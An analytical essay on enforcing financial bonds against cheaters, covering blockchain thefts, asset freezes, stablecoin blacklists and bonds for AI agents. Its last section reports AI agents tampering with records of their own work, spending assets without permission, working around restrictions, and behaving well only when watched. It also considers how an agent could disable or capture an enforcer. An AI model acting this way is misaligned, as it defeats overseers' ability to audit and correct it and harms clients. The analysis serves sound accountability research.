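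In 2024, Buterin outlined an emergency fork in case migration came too late. Users would revert the chain to the last block before the thefts, stop accepting old signatures, and let owners reclaim accounts by proving that they know the secret seed from which their wallet derived its key. An attacker who computes the key from the curve does not learn the seed. The fork could rescue a bond contract that recognises the exchange by its address, since the exchange would reclaim the same address. A contract that checks old-style signatures itself would still accept forgeries, or would lock permanently if the fork disabled that check.

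Freezing accounts whose public keys are visible is cruder. In 2025, Jameson Lopp and other Bitcoin developers proposed a deadline after which the network would reject the old types of signature. A freeze blocks thieves but also owners who missed the deadline. If the exchange's account were frozen while the trader's bond was due to return by default, the trader would escape the penalty.

The exchange and the trader can avoid this by agreeing to move the bond early, in a single transaction that keeps the money locked throughout. An honest trader has little reason to refuse, but one who has already cheated may prefer to keep the old contract and wait for an attack to become practical.

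### An emergency or an orderly migration?

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to assume that RSA, an older system based on factoring large numbers, was affected too. Baird quotes him as warning that "this is no longer a drill". Drake urged the cryptocurrency industry to prepare for every outcome. If Prince were right about RSA, attackers could also open the time locks described earlier before they were due. But the NSA still recommends RSA with large keys for some purposes, and Valsorda considers it adequate as a stopgap.

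*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports the opposite reaction from experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The article appeared two days before the labs' statement, which does not refute it because a real weakness can still require too many resources to exploit. The experts still wanted companies to migrate quickly, so the dispute is mostly about whether to act before the replacements have been thoroughly tested.

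Secrecy is a reason to act quickly, because nobody outside a small group can estimate how much time is left. The labs warned that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. But hurried changes to a blockchain can also do damage. Three development teams missed the wrong address that stopped Holesky for two weeks, even though they faced no emergency, and Drake and Sanso had to warn Tornado Cash users about fake recovery services.

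If replacing the trader's contract costs $5,000, it is worth doing when the chance of somebody forging a release before the bond expires exceeds one in 300. But replacing the signatures of every Ethereum validator makes more than $60 billion of bonds depend on new code at once, so a few extra months of testing could justify a much larger risk of forgery.

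## Freezing assets from outside: the Kelp DAO theft, stablecoin issuers and sanctions

An attacker who forges a signature or exploits a flaw in a contract ends up with money that every node records as the attacker's own. The victims may still get it back if somebody outside the contract has control over the money, such as the company that issues a token, an exchange where the thief tries to sell it, or a committee that can change a blockchain's rules. In April 2026, one such committee froze about $71 million stolen in an attack on Kelp DAO.

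### The Kelp DAO theft, April 2026

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ETH its owners have staked. Its bridge was supposed to release rsETH on Ethereum only after somebody had destroyed the same amount on another blockchain. A single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, checked whether they had.

BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) describes how the attackers deceived the verifier on 18 April. They broke into two of the servers it used to read the other blockchain and installed software that sent false data to the verifier and correct data to everyone else, including LayerZero's monitors. They then flooded the remaining servers with traffic, so the verifier fell back on the two they controlled. It approved a transfer of 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, that nobody had sent. The forgery is still visible in the records because Ethereum accepted message 308 from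 a blockchain that had sent only 307.

A second verifier with its own servers would probably have rejected the transfer. LayerZero blamed Kelp for relying on a single verifier, and Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default setup, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

Kelp paused its contracts within 46 minutes, which stopped the theft of another 40,000 rsETH, but the attackers were already exchanging the rsETH they had. They deposited 89,567 rsETH with Aave, a lending service that runs as smart contracts, borrowed about $200 million against it, almost all in ETH, and abandoned the loan. Aave's price feed valued the unbacked rsETH the same as backed rsETH. Aave lent up to 93% of the value of rsETH deposited, while its competitor Spark lent up to 72%.

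Aave froze its rsETH markets on 19 April and its ETH markets on five blockchains the next day, although the attackers had borrowed on only two of them. The five ETH markets held about $6.7 billion in reserves, and most of the people whose money was stuck had never used rsETH.

### Moving ETH without the holder's signature

The attackers left 30,766 ETH on Arbitrum, the optimistic rollup. Arbitrum's Security Council has twelve members, and any nine of them can change its core contracts immediately, without a vote of the Arbitrum DAO. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) and BlockSec's analysis explain what the Council did with that power:

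1. Anyone can send a transaction to Arbitrum from Ethereum through a contract called the inbox. The inbox labels each message with its sender's address, and for some messages Arbitrum relies on that label instead of checking a signature.
2. The Council replaced the inbox's program with one that let the caller choose the label.
3. It sent an order to transfer the 30,766 ETH, labelled with the attackers' address.
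4. Arbitrum carried out the order and moved the ETH to an address ending in 0DA0, where it would stay until the DAO decided what to do with it.
5. The Council put the old program back.

The Council put the forged order and its changes to the inbox into one Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the inbox while it was altered. It didn't need the attackers' key or consent. If the exchange kept the trader's $1.5 million bond on Arbitrum, the same nine people could take it or return it early.

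BlockSec times the transfer at 03:35 UTC on 21 April, more than two days after the theft, so the attackers had had plenty of time to move the ETH off Arbitrum. Less than five hours after the transfer, one of their Ethereum addresses began to split up its holdings, and by the next day they had spread or were spreading about 50,000 ETH across 103 addresses. Another 25,700 ETH remained untouched in a single address. BlockSec calculates that 31 per cent of the proceeds were frozen or intercepted at that point. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* cites the investigator ZachXBT, who saw the attackers start converting their ETH to bitcoin after the freeze, though they may have planned to do so anyway.

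### Who gets the frozen money?

Aave, Kelp and LayerZero set up a relief fund called DeFi United. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) puts its pledges at over $300 million by 30 April, more than the value of the stolen tokens. According to Unchained, the organisers were counting on the frozen ETH as the largest contribution, and 99 per cent of early votes in the DAO supported handing it over.

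Other victims of North Korea then claimed the frozen ETH. On 1 May the lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice and three writs on the DAO's forum, as The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told the DAO that a federal court in New York had authorised them. His clients held unpaid American judgments against North Korea. One group had won more than $300 million in 2015, and Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* gives the other two awards as $169 million and $378 million. Together the clients were owed roughly twelve times what the Council had frozen.

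Their argument depended on who the thieves were. LayerZero had attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group, and US law lets victims of state-sponsored terrorism seize certain assets of the state responsible. The Council had relied on law enforcement's information about the attackers' identity, so part of its justification for the freeze also helped the creditors. Aave's company asked the court to cancel the notice, arguing that thieves do not own what they steal. That is an old and strong rule of property law, but a restraining notice can hold up a payment long before a court decides who is right.

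Binance planned for such claims when it asked the same DAO in November for the funds frozen after the Binance theft of 29 October. The Council had used its inbox method again to freeze 8,426 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. According to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, three Binance companies offer the Council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs unlimited compensation for any legal consequences, and the transfer stops if a court forbids it.

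The second freeze came about four hours after the theft began. Releasing the money takes much longer, an estimated 49 days, including two weeks of discussion and informal voting, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 days of waiting and execution. By December the binding vote had 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Fast freezing and slow release also suit a bond, because a mistaken release may cost the exchange everything, far more than the interest an honest trader loses in a mistaken freeze.

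### How a stablecoin issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Their contracts contain a list of blocked addresses and consult it at every transfer. A freeze usually goes like this:

1. The police, a court or a victim asks the issuer to act and names the addresses, often with a report that traces the money.
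2. The issuer's staff check the evidence and decide whether the law or company policy calls for a freeze.
3. Staff with the right keys sign a transaction that adds the addresses to the list.
4. Once that transaction is in a block, the contract rejects any transfer out of those addresses. The tokens stay where they are, but their holder cannot use them.

Tether can also destroy the blocked tokens and issue replacements to the victim. It protects this power with a multisig contract, which creates a delay between the third and fourth steps because the first signature is public before the last one arrives. AMLBot, which sells compliance software, calculated in 2025 that holders had used this delay to move about $78 million of USDT since 2017.

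Tether often acts on an informal request from the police, while Circle generally waits for a court order or another legal obligation. By AMLBot's count, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025, and Circle froze $109 million at 372. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep in that theft, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Circle's freeze that night was over seven times its total for the previous three years.

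The size of the theft probably helped the freeze. Nobody can sell $1.8 billion of stablecoins in 40 minutes without moving the market, but the trader could swap $1 million for ETH in a single transaction, within seconds. The trader's fraud is also too small to prompt an urgent response from compliance staff.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to seize, freeze or burn their tokens, and to do so on a lawful order. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers must meet the same requirement before American trading platforms may offer their tokens. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027. A court could then have the issuer seize or burn the trader's bond even if the exchange no longer existed, provided the money was still in a stablecoin when the order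 arrived. The Act does not guarantee a response within 40 minutes, so a response that fast will still depend on the issuer's own judgement.

### Tracing and exchange blacklists

Bitcoin and ETH have no issuer, but thieves who want ordinary money usually have to sell them somewhere. Exchanges therefore check deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, mostly from tracing companies. If an address matches, the exchange can lock the account and call the police.

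Tracers start from the theft and follow each transfer. On Bitcoin, they also group addresses that jointly fund a transaction, assuming that one owner holds all the keys needed to sign it. Binance keeps a "living list" of 26,000 addresses connected with the theft it suffered, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. It also obtained a worldwide freezing order from an Abu Dhabi court and can serve it on the unknown thieves through the blockchain. Such an order gives exchanges a legal reason to hold the money, but nodes will still process the thieves' transactions.

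Thieves respond by splitting the loot and changing it into something else. Bybit's attackers converted 83 per cent of the stolen ETH to bitcoin within eleven days, spread over nearly 7,000 addresses. Most of it went through THORChain, a network for swapping assets between blockchains that no single company runs. Some of THORChain's validators voted to halt trading in ETH, but others soon reversed the halt. Bybit offered 10 per cent of whatever people recovered, half to those who traced it and half to those who froze it. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, twice published figures for the result:

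| Share of the stolen ETH | 4 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 77% | 68.6% |
| No longer traceable | 20% | 27.6% |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.8% |

Two months of work by much of the industry froze about $54 million of roughly $1.4 billion. Tracking the money was of little use when nobody along the way was willing and able to stop it. Separately, the issuer of a token called cmETH recovered 15,000 of them, worth about $43 million, because a built-in withdrawal delay kept the attackers from cashing them in before the issuer acted.

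More of the funds stolen from Binance were in tokens with an issuer. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) reports that about $2.7 billion, or 42 per cent of the stolen funds, was frozen. Binance put the figure at roughly $3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The attackers still had about $2.4 billion in ETH and bitcoin and were converting other assets. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that they had converted $175 million into about 2,300 bitcoin by 7 November.

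### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Tracing becomes much harder when the money passes through Tornado Cash, because its proofs do not reveal which deposit a withdrawal came from. If a pool has had 1,000 deposits of equal size, the tracer has 1,000 possible sources for a withdrawal.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million laundered by the Lazarus Group. Circle promptly blocked about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. The service's ETH pools kept working because their contracts were immutable and had no administrator who could obey an order.

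Many block producers tried to comply by leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. At the peak, in November 2022, almost four out of five Ethereum blocks came through services that excluded these transactions. But a transaction needs only one block to include it, so if 79 per cent of blocks exclude it, it waits about five blocks, or one minute, on average.

Six Tornado Cash users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, but the court held that immutable contracts are not property because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

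The ruling might not protect a bond in an immutable contract, because the money inside still belongs to somebody. A government could sanction the trader and forbid everyone to deal with them. But the contract would still pay out on the agreed date, and the sanctions would matter only once the trader needed a bank, an exchange or a law-abiding customer. If a contract can be upgraded, a government can pressure whoever holds the keys.

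### How much deterrence a freeze adds

All of these remedies come after the automatic penalty has failed. Take the worst case from the deterrence condition, an attack on the exchange that always succeeds. The trader then keeps the gain G and recovers the bond B, at a cost of c. If outsiders freeze a share q of both, compliance pays when

q(G + B) + c ≥ G.

Without a freeze, no bond was large enough. With G at $1 million and c at $50,000, the shares frozen in the three thefts give these results:

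| Theft | Share frozen | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | 42% | $1.3 million |
| Kelp DAO, 2026 | 31% | $2.1 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3.8% | $24 million |

Outsiders cannot be relied on to freeze as much as they did after the Binance theft. If they could, the trader's $1.5 million bond would be enough even though the exchange never managed to collect it. The differences in the table come largely from which assets each victim owned and where the thieves left them. A trader who plans ahead can ask to be paid in bitcoin, or convert everything before anyone notices, which brings q close to zero.

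People can freeze more by stopping a whole blockchain. In 2022 an attacker created about $570 million of BNB, a token linked to Binance, and the validators of BNB Chain halted it. Matthews (2026) reports in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* that the attacker got away with around $115 million. About 80 per cent therefore stayed within reach. The halt also stopped everybody else's transactions, which makes it too disruptive a way to catch one dishonest trader.

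Posting the bond in a stablecoin helps a little. If the contract waits two days between approving a return and paying it out, the exchange's staff or lawyers can use that time to ask the issuer for a freeze. Each bond then needs its own address, because the issuer can only freeze whole addresses, and freezing a shared one would lock up other traders' money too. This protects the bond but not the $1 million gain, and it does nothing against an offender who was never after tokens, such as a rival who wanted to ruin the exchange.

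### Is human discretion a weakness?

Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts a dumb idea because human process is a security feature. He was responding to the SCONE-bench study, in which AI agents exploited real contracts. The thefts at Kelp and Binance support him on one point, since every node accepted the thieves' transfers as valid and people had to recognise them as thefts. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, added that judges and juries exist to correct manipulated agreements, so a system that removes them cannot remedy fraud.

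Opponents argue that anyone who can freeze a thief's money can freeze anyone's, and that an offender can coerce, deceive or capture whoever holds that power. Robby Greenfield, replying to the Council's announcement in April, thought the freeze was right but noted that nine people had shown they could impersonate any address. He asked what would stop them from adding the function again. Another participant answered that the Council had acted within a narrow scope. BlockSec's reading that the Council is limited by custom rather than code is more accurate. Six months later the Council added the function again, for a purpose few people would object to.

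Deception has already worked on a small scale. After the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a prankster used it to send small amounts of ETH to celebrities, and Aave's website blocked some of the addresses that had received them. Criminals have also used hacked police email accounts to send technology companies urgent requests for customers' data. A forged request to freeze an honest trader's stablecoins could look much the same, and the trader would have to prove their innocence to a compliance department.

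I would not call either side simply right, because they are worried about different mistakes.

A committee can judge whether a transfer is a theft or a sale, which a contract cannot do, but it can be persuaded to treat a sale as a theft. That mistake does less harm if the people who can freeze money cannot spend it and someone else decides on its release. Arbitrum separated these powers both times, although its code did not require the Council to do so.

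Like the exchange, an outside enforcer can be disabled. The Council needs nine of its twelve members to sign a freeze, so an attacker can prevent one by keeping four from signing. If the attacker has an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping each member, the chance of stopping at least four is about 51 per cent. The attacker only has to stop them until it has moved the stolen assets to another blockchain.

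## Bonds for AI agents and the agents that could attack them

The thieves at Kelp DAO and Binance were people, as were the committee members who froze part of the stolen funds. In the markets developers were building in late 2026, an AI agent can take on a job and handle a client's money, and another agent may judge the result. A bond in such a market has to work against software that can analyze the enforcer's code, run continuously and run many copies of itself.

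*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is one of two draft Ethereum standards that supply much of the groundwork. It proposes public registries that give each agent an identity, collect feedback from its clients and record independent checks of its work. The standard leaves stakes and slashing to whoever runs the checks, so registering an agent puts no money at risk. Registration also doesn't show that the agent works. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that most of the identities in them never become active agents. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of identities lack the expected link to a description of the agent.

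### One job, from escrow to forfeiture

The second standard, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), handles payment. Suppose a company hires an agent to clean up its customer database for $2,000:

1. The company creates the job and names the agent, an expiry date and an evaluator, which may be a person, a program or the company itself.
2. The two sides agree on the price, and the company pays $2,000 into the contract.
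3. The agent does the work and submits a digital fingerprint of the result.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the company. Nobody can appeal.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund.

If the evaluator doesn't rule before the job expires, the client gets its $2,000 back. A dishonest client can therefore keep the evaluator offline until then and end up with both the finished work and the money. An agent that has done bad work gains nothing by silencing the evaluator, because it gets paid only on approval. Either side would benefit from controlling the evaluator. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant suggests that evaluators post stakes and that software assign them at random, so that a client cannot pick a friendly one. The sample contract published with the standard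 is also upgradable, so a thief with the administrator's key could take the money held for every open job.

If the agent deletes half the customer records, it can lose at most its fee under this standard. A separate contract has to hold a bond against that kind of damage.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a bond for harm that people can measure and partly repair. In its main example, an AI agent works on a database. Before the agent gets access, its operator registers what the agent may change, how to restore a backup, how to calculate the payout and what counts as evidence. The example caps the payout at $1,000 and sets the bond at $10,000. If the agent deletes too much, a repair program runs first. Signed records of the deletion and the repair then determine the payment for whatever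 is still missing, and the contract pays unless somebody disputes the claim in time. If only the operator's software signed the records, arbitrators decide instead.

In simulated database failures, this roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. A central escrow service applying the same payout rule did exactly as well, but the blockchain version also prevents the operator from withholding the money or suppressing a dispute.

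In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), the agent's provider makes promises that a program can check, such as sending email only to listed addresses. In the paper's example, each breach pays the user 0.1 ETH from a reserve of 1 ETH. Software around the agent records every action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. A user who notices a breach posts a small bond and files a claim, and the provider then has three days to give a verifier the full record. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user gets paid as if the verifier had confirmed the breach.

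On three sets of test tasks, the checks caught a breach in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one and raised false alarms in 6.7 per cent of the clean runs. After the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record permissions in machine-readable form, those rates rose to 79.8 and 7.4 per cent. Under the earlier condition for false accusations, deterring a $1 million gain would require a bond of $1.76 million before the change and $1.38 million after it, so the trader's $1.5 million bond would be enough only after the change.

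The results behind these averages vary widely. The checks caught 93 per cent of successful attacks that used planted instructions, but only 18 per cent of the runs in which customer-service agents broke their rules. With the better records, they caught 60 per cent of those runs. Hua and colleagues applied the checks to recordings of past runs, so no agent was trying to evade them.

### Burn the bond or pay the victim?

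Both designs pay the forfeited money to the injured party, whereas blockchains usually burn it. *STAKESURE* would spend slashed bonds on insurance, which users would buy at auction to cover their losses if somebody reverses their transactions. *AgentCity* sends half of each slashed stake to an insurance pool and half to the treasury, and a human adjudicator must authorise every payout from the pool.

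When a bond pays victims, the offender can pose as one. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who knows how to trigger a breach can do so in its own sessions and collect its own reserve before real customers file their claims. With a reserve of 1 ETH and payouts of 0.1 ETH, ten sham claims would empty it. They describe this as an attack that works only once, because anyone can see the empty reserve and the provider's reputation suffers. But that does little to protect customers if the provider was already planning to leave.

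The trader could do the same on a larger scale. If an accomplice poses as the cheated buyer and collects the whole $1.5 million, the forfeiture costs the trader nothing. If the contract burns half and pays out half, the trader loses $750,000, which is still less than the $1 million gain. At a 90 per cent chance of detection, the bond would have to be about $2.2 million to deter the trader, and real victims could recover only half of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit this fraud in another way by paying only for measured damage, so the accomplice must show a real loss. However, victims whose losses are hard to measure get less or have to go to arbitration.

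An insurer can pay victims an amount that does not depend on the offender's own bond. *Insured Agents* (Hu, 2025) proposes specialised insurer agents that post stakes on behalf of working agents in return for premiums. The insurers inspect the evidence for a claim inside secure enclaves, which an owner with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat. Another proposed framework combines risk assessment, underwriting and compensation in a single transaction, so users know in advance what they will receive if the agent fails.

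Such insurance needs reliable prices. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers already cover much of the risk from AI agents under existing policies but haven't priced it, and that more insurers are excluding it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) find in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that it is still unclear who should bear these losses and at what price.

### A good reputation can make theft more tempting

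Hiring only agents with good records may not remove the need for bonds. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that chooses in each period whether to work honestly or to steal from the money it handles and start again under a new name. A better record brings the agent more business, so it has more to lose by stealing, but it also has more money to steal.

Take an agent that handles $1 million per period, earns a 6 per cent fee and could steal 70 per cent. It values income in each period at 90 per cent of income in the period before. Its honest fees are then worth

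$60,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $600,000,

while theft yields $700,000 at once. (This leaves out the cost of starting again and what the agent could earn under its new name.) Both figures grow in proportion to the money it handles, so a better reputation only widens the gap.

Now suppose the agent must post a 30 per cent stake, and locking it up costs 3 per cent of the stake per period. Theft then yields $400,000 after the forfeiture, while honesty is worth $510,000. In this example, honesty is worth more than theft once the stake exceeds about 14 per cent, or $143,000.

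Locking up that money makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, even for agents that would never steal, so they gain less from a better reputation and put less effort into their work. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents theft. They also suggest paying a return on the locked money to reduce the burden on honest agents. In their model, theft becomes more tempting when an offender can keep part of its old record, so a market should make offenders rebuild their records from zero.

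### Checking each action before it runs

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* tries to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside world. For each action it requests, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. This leaves the difficult part to the agent, because a proof can be hard to find but is easy to check.

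In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an AI model, chosen by both parties, rates at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed. It requests a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded, so a second request returns the same 5. Later the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that request too. The agency's €300 fee stays in escrow until the agent proves that it has made the bookings and obtained the visa. If it hasn't done so after 30 days, the family gets the €300 back.

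This protection extends to malicious agents, but only for the terms the parties wrote down. The model rates hotels from photographs and reviews, so a hotel with misleading photographs might get an 8. The Airlock would then allow a booking the family would have refused.

### What each design assumes about the enforcer

| Work | What it takes for granted | Attacks it considers |
|---|---|---|
| Gatta and colleagues | A thief always loses the stake | None on the enforcer |
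| Hua and colleagues | The blockchain runs, the verifier is honest and the agent cannot change the recording software | Altered or missing records, false claims and a provider that drains its own reserve |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The blockchain and its contracts work | Inflated claims, and watchers who are absent or collude |
| *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | The Airlock isolates the agent, and its proof checker and descriptions of the tools are correct | Any request that an agent makes from inside |

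Bindschaedler and colleagues come closest to modelling an attack on the enforcer. In their simulation, losses rose about fivefold with nobody to challenge inflated claims. When watchers colluded, the system wrongly rejected claims at a rate of 58 per cent. But the simulated attackers follow a fixed script. None of these models includes an agent that compares the cost of disabling the enforcer with the bond it would save, a comparison the deterrence condition requires.

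Hua and colleagues also leave out the two attacks that would matter most against their design: changing the recording software and handing the work to another agent that nobody records. An agent with full control of the computer it runs on might be able to do either. The researchers intend their design to cover deliberate breaches as well as accidents, but they leave stronger attackers to future work.

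### Who bears the loss?

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that the legal party to an agent's transactions is still a person or an institution. When an agent's bond is forfeited, the agent's owner usually pays. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* observes that a legal obligation would not by itself give an agent a reason to care about breaking it. The same is true of a bond, which affects the agent's choices only if the agent values the money or its owner's interests.

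Let w be the weight an agent gives to a dollar of its owner's losses, compared with a dollar of its own gain. If nobody attacks the enforcer, the condition for honesty becomes wdB ≥ G. With G at $1 million and d at 0.9, an agent that weighs the two equally (w = 1) needs a bond of $1.1 million. At w = 0.1 the bond must be $11.1 million, and at w = 0 no bond is large enough.

Defenders of bonds can reply that the agent doesn't have to care about the bond, because its owner chooses it, sets its permissions and supervises it. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, a $1.5 million bond costs its owner an expected $27,000 a year. The owner should be willing to pay up to $13,500 a year for supervision that halves the risk. This argument is good for ordinary errors, which owners can find by testing, but weaker for an agent that behaves well whenever somebody is watching, because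 the owner may be unable to tell it from a safe one.

Owners also have less control than the argument requires. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that when agents deal with strangers on the open internet, the organisation that deployed them cannot implement many of the necessary controls. A bond that punishes owners for failures they could not have prevented works more like a tax, which may reduce the number of agents without making the remaining ones safer.

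If the owner is the one who wants to cheat, the penalty would fall on someone who does care about the money. The agent then matters as the owner's tool, because it may find a way to disable the enforcer for much less than a human attacker would charge.

### What models have done without permission

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a research model had spent a third party's test-network ETH without permission. The same month, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

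These disclosures show that models can use assets that aren't theirs and cross limits that people have set. They do not show that a model would deliberately disable an enforcer to save a bond. But a model that treats restrictions as obstacles to its task might disable an enforcer just to finish the task. That would do the same damage, and the size of the bond would make no difference.

The evidence about tampering with records is more direct. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had researched ways to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, they had altered the results that their tools returned. The figure comes from a known incident, so it is not a rate for ordinary use, but it is still a good reason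 not to let an agent keep the only copy of evidence against it.

### An agent that needs to succeed only once

Reputation deters an agent that expects to need more work. But an agent might gain so much from one breach that it never has to deal with anyone again. In the example based on Gatta and colleagues' model, such an agent compares a single honest fee with the whole theft, which raises the smallest sufficient stake from $143,000 to about $660,000. The higher figure still assumes that the enforcer always collects. If the agent wants something that money can't replace, such as lasting access to a computer system, there may be no sufficient stake.

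An advantage of prevention is that the default is inaction. An agent that crashes the Airlock also stops its own actions, so it has to capture the Airlock or escape from it instead. Prevention can also protect things that no payment restores, such as the secrecy of a passport. But an outage stops honest work, and the parties have to foresee each kind of harm and describe it precisely. The Airlock also holds the escrow and enforces the spending limit, so an agent that captures it defeats both. A bond held by a separate institution would survive that attack, which is an argument for using one alongside the Airlock.

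Staged exposure means trusting the agent with small sums first. If its limit starts at $10,000 and doubles after each month without a breach, it passes $1 million after seven months. Careless agents, and dishonest ones that cannot wait, are likely to reveal themselves while little is at stake. A patient dishonest agent can behave well until the limit is high enough to make a breach worthwhile, and its clean record makes clients trust it more. It may not have to wait if it can copy itself, because a hundred copies with a $10,000 limit each control $1 million on the first day. The limit would have to apply to all the copies together, which is hard to arrange where new identities are easy to create.

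Capping what an agent can gain from any one breach works even against an agent that doesn't care about the future, provided it still weighs costs against gains. If disabling the enforcer costs $50,000 and the most an agent can gain is $50,000, the attack makes no profit even if it always succeeds. But the designer has to know the cost of an attack, and better AI may lower that cost. If it falls to $5,000, the cap has to fall to $5,000 too.

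The cap must also apply to the total that a single attack would release. Twenty jobs with a $50,000 limit each put $1 million at stake if they all depend on the same enforcer. Larger jobs become slower, since a $1 million purchase would need twenty payments, with time between them to check that the goods exist. Some harms cannot be divided, because an agent that can read a customer list can leak the whole list. Where the cap works, forfeiture is still needed for agents that cheat without attacking anything, but the bond can be small. With a $50,000 cap and a 90 per cent chance of detection, a bond of about $56,000 is enough.
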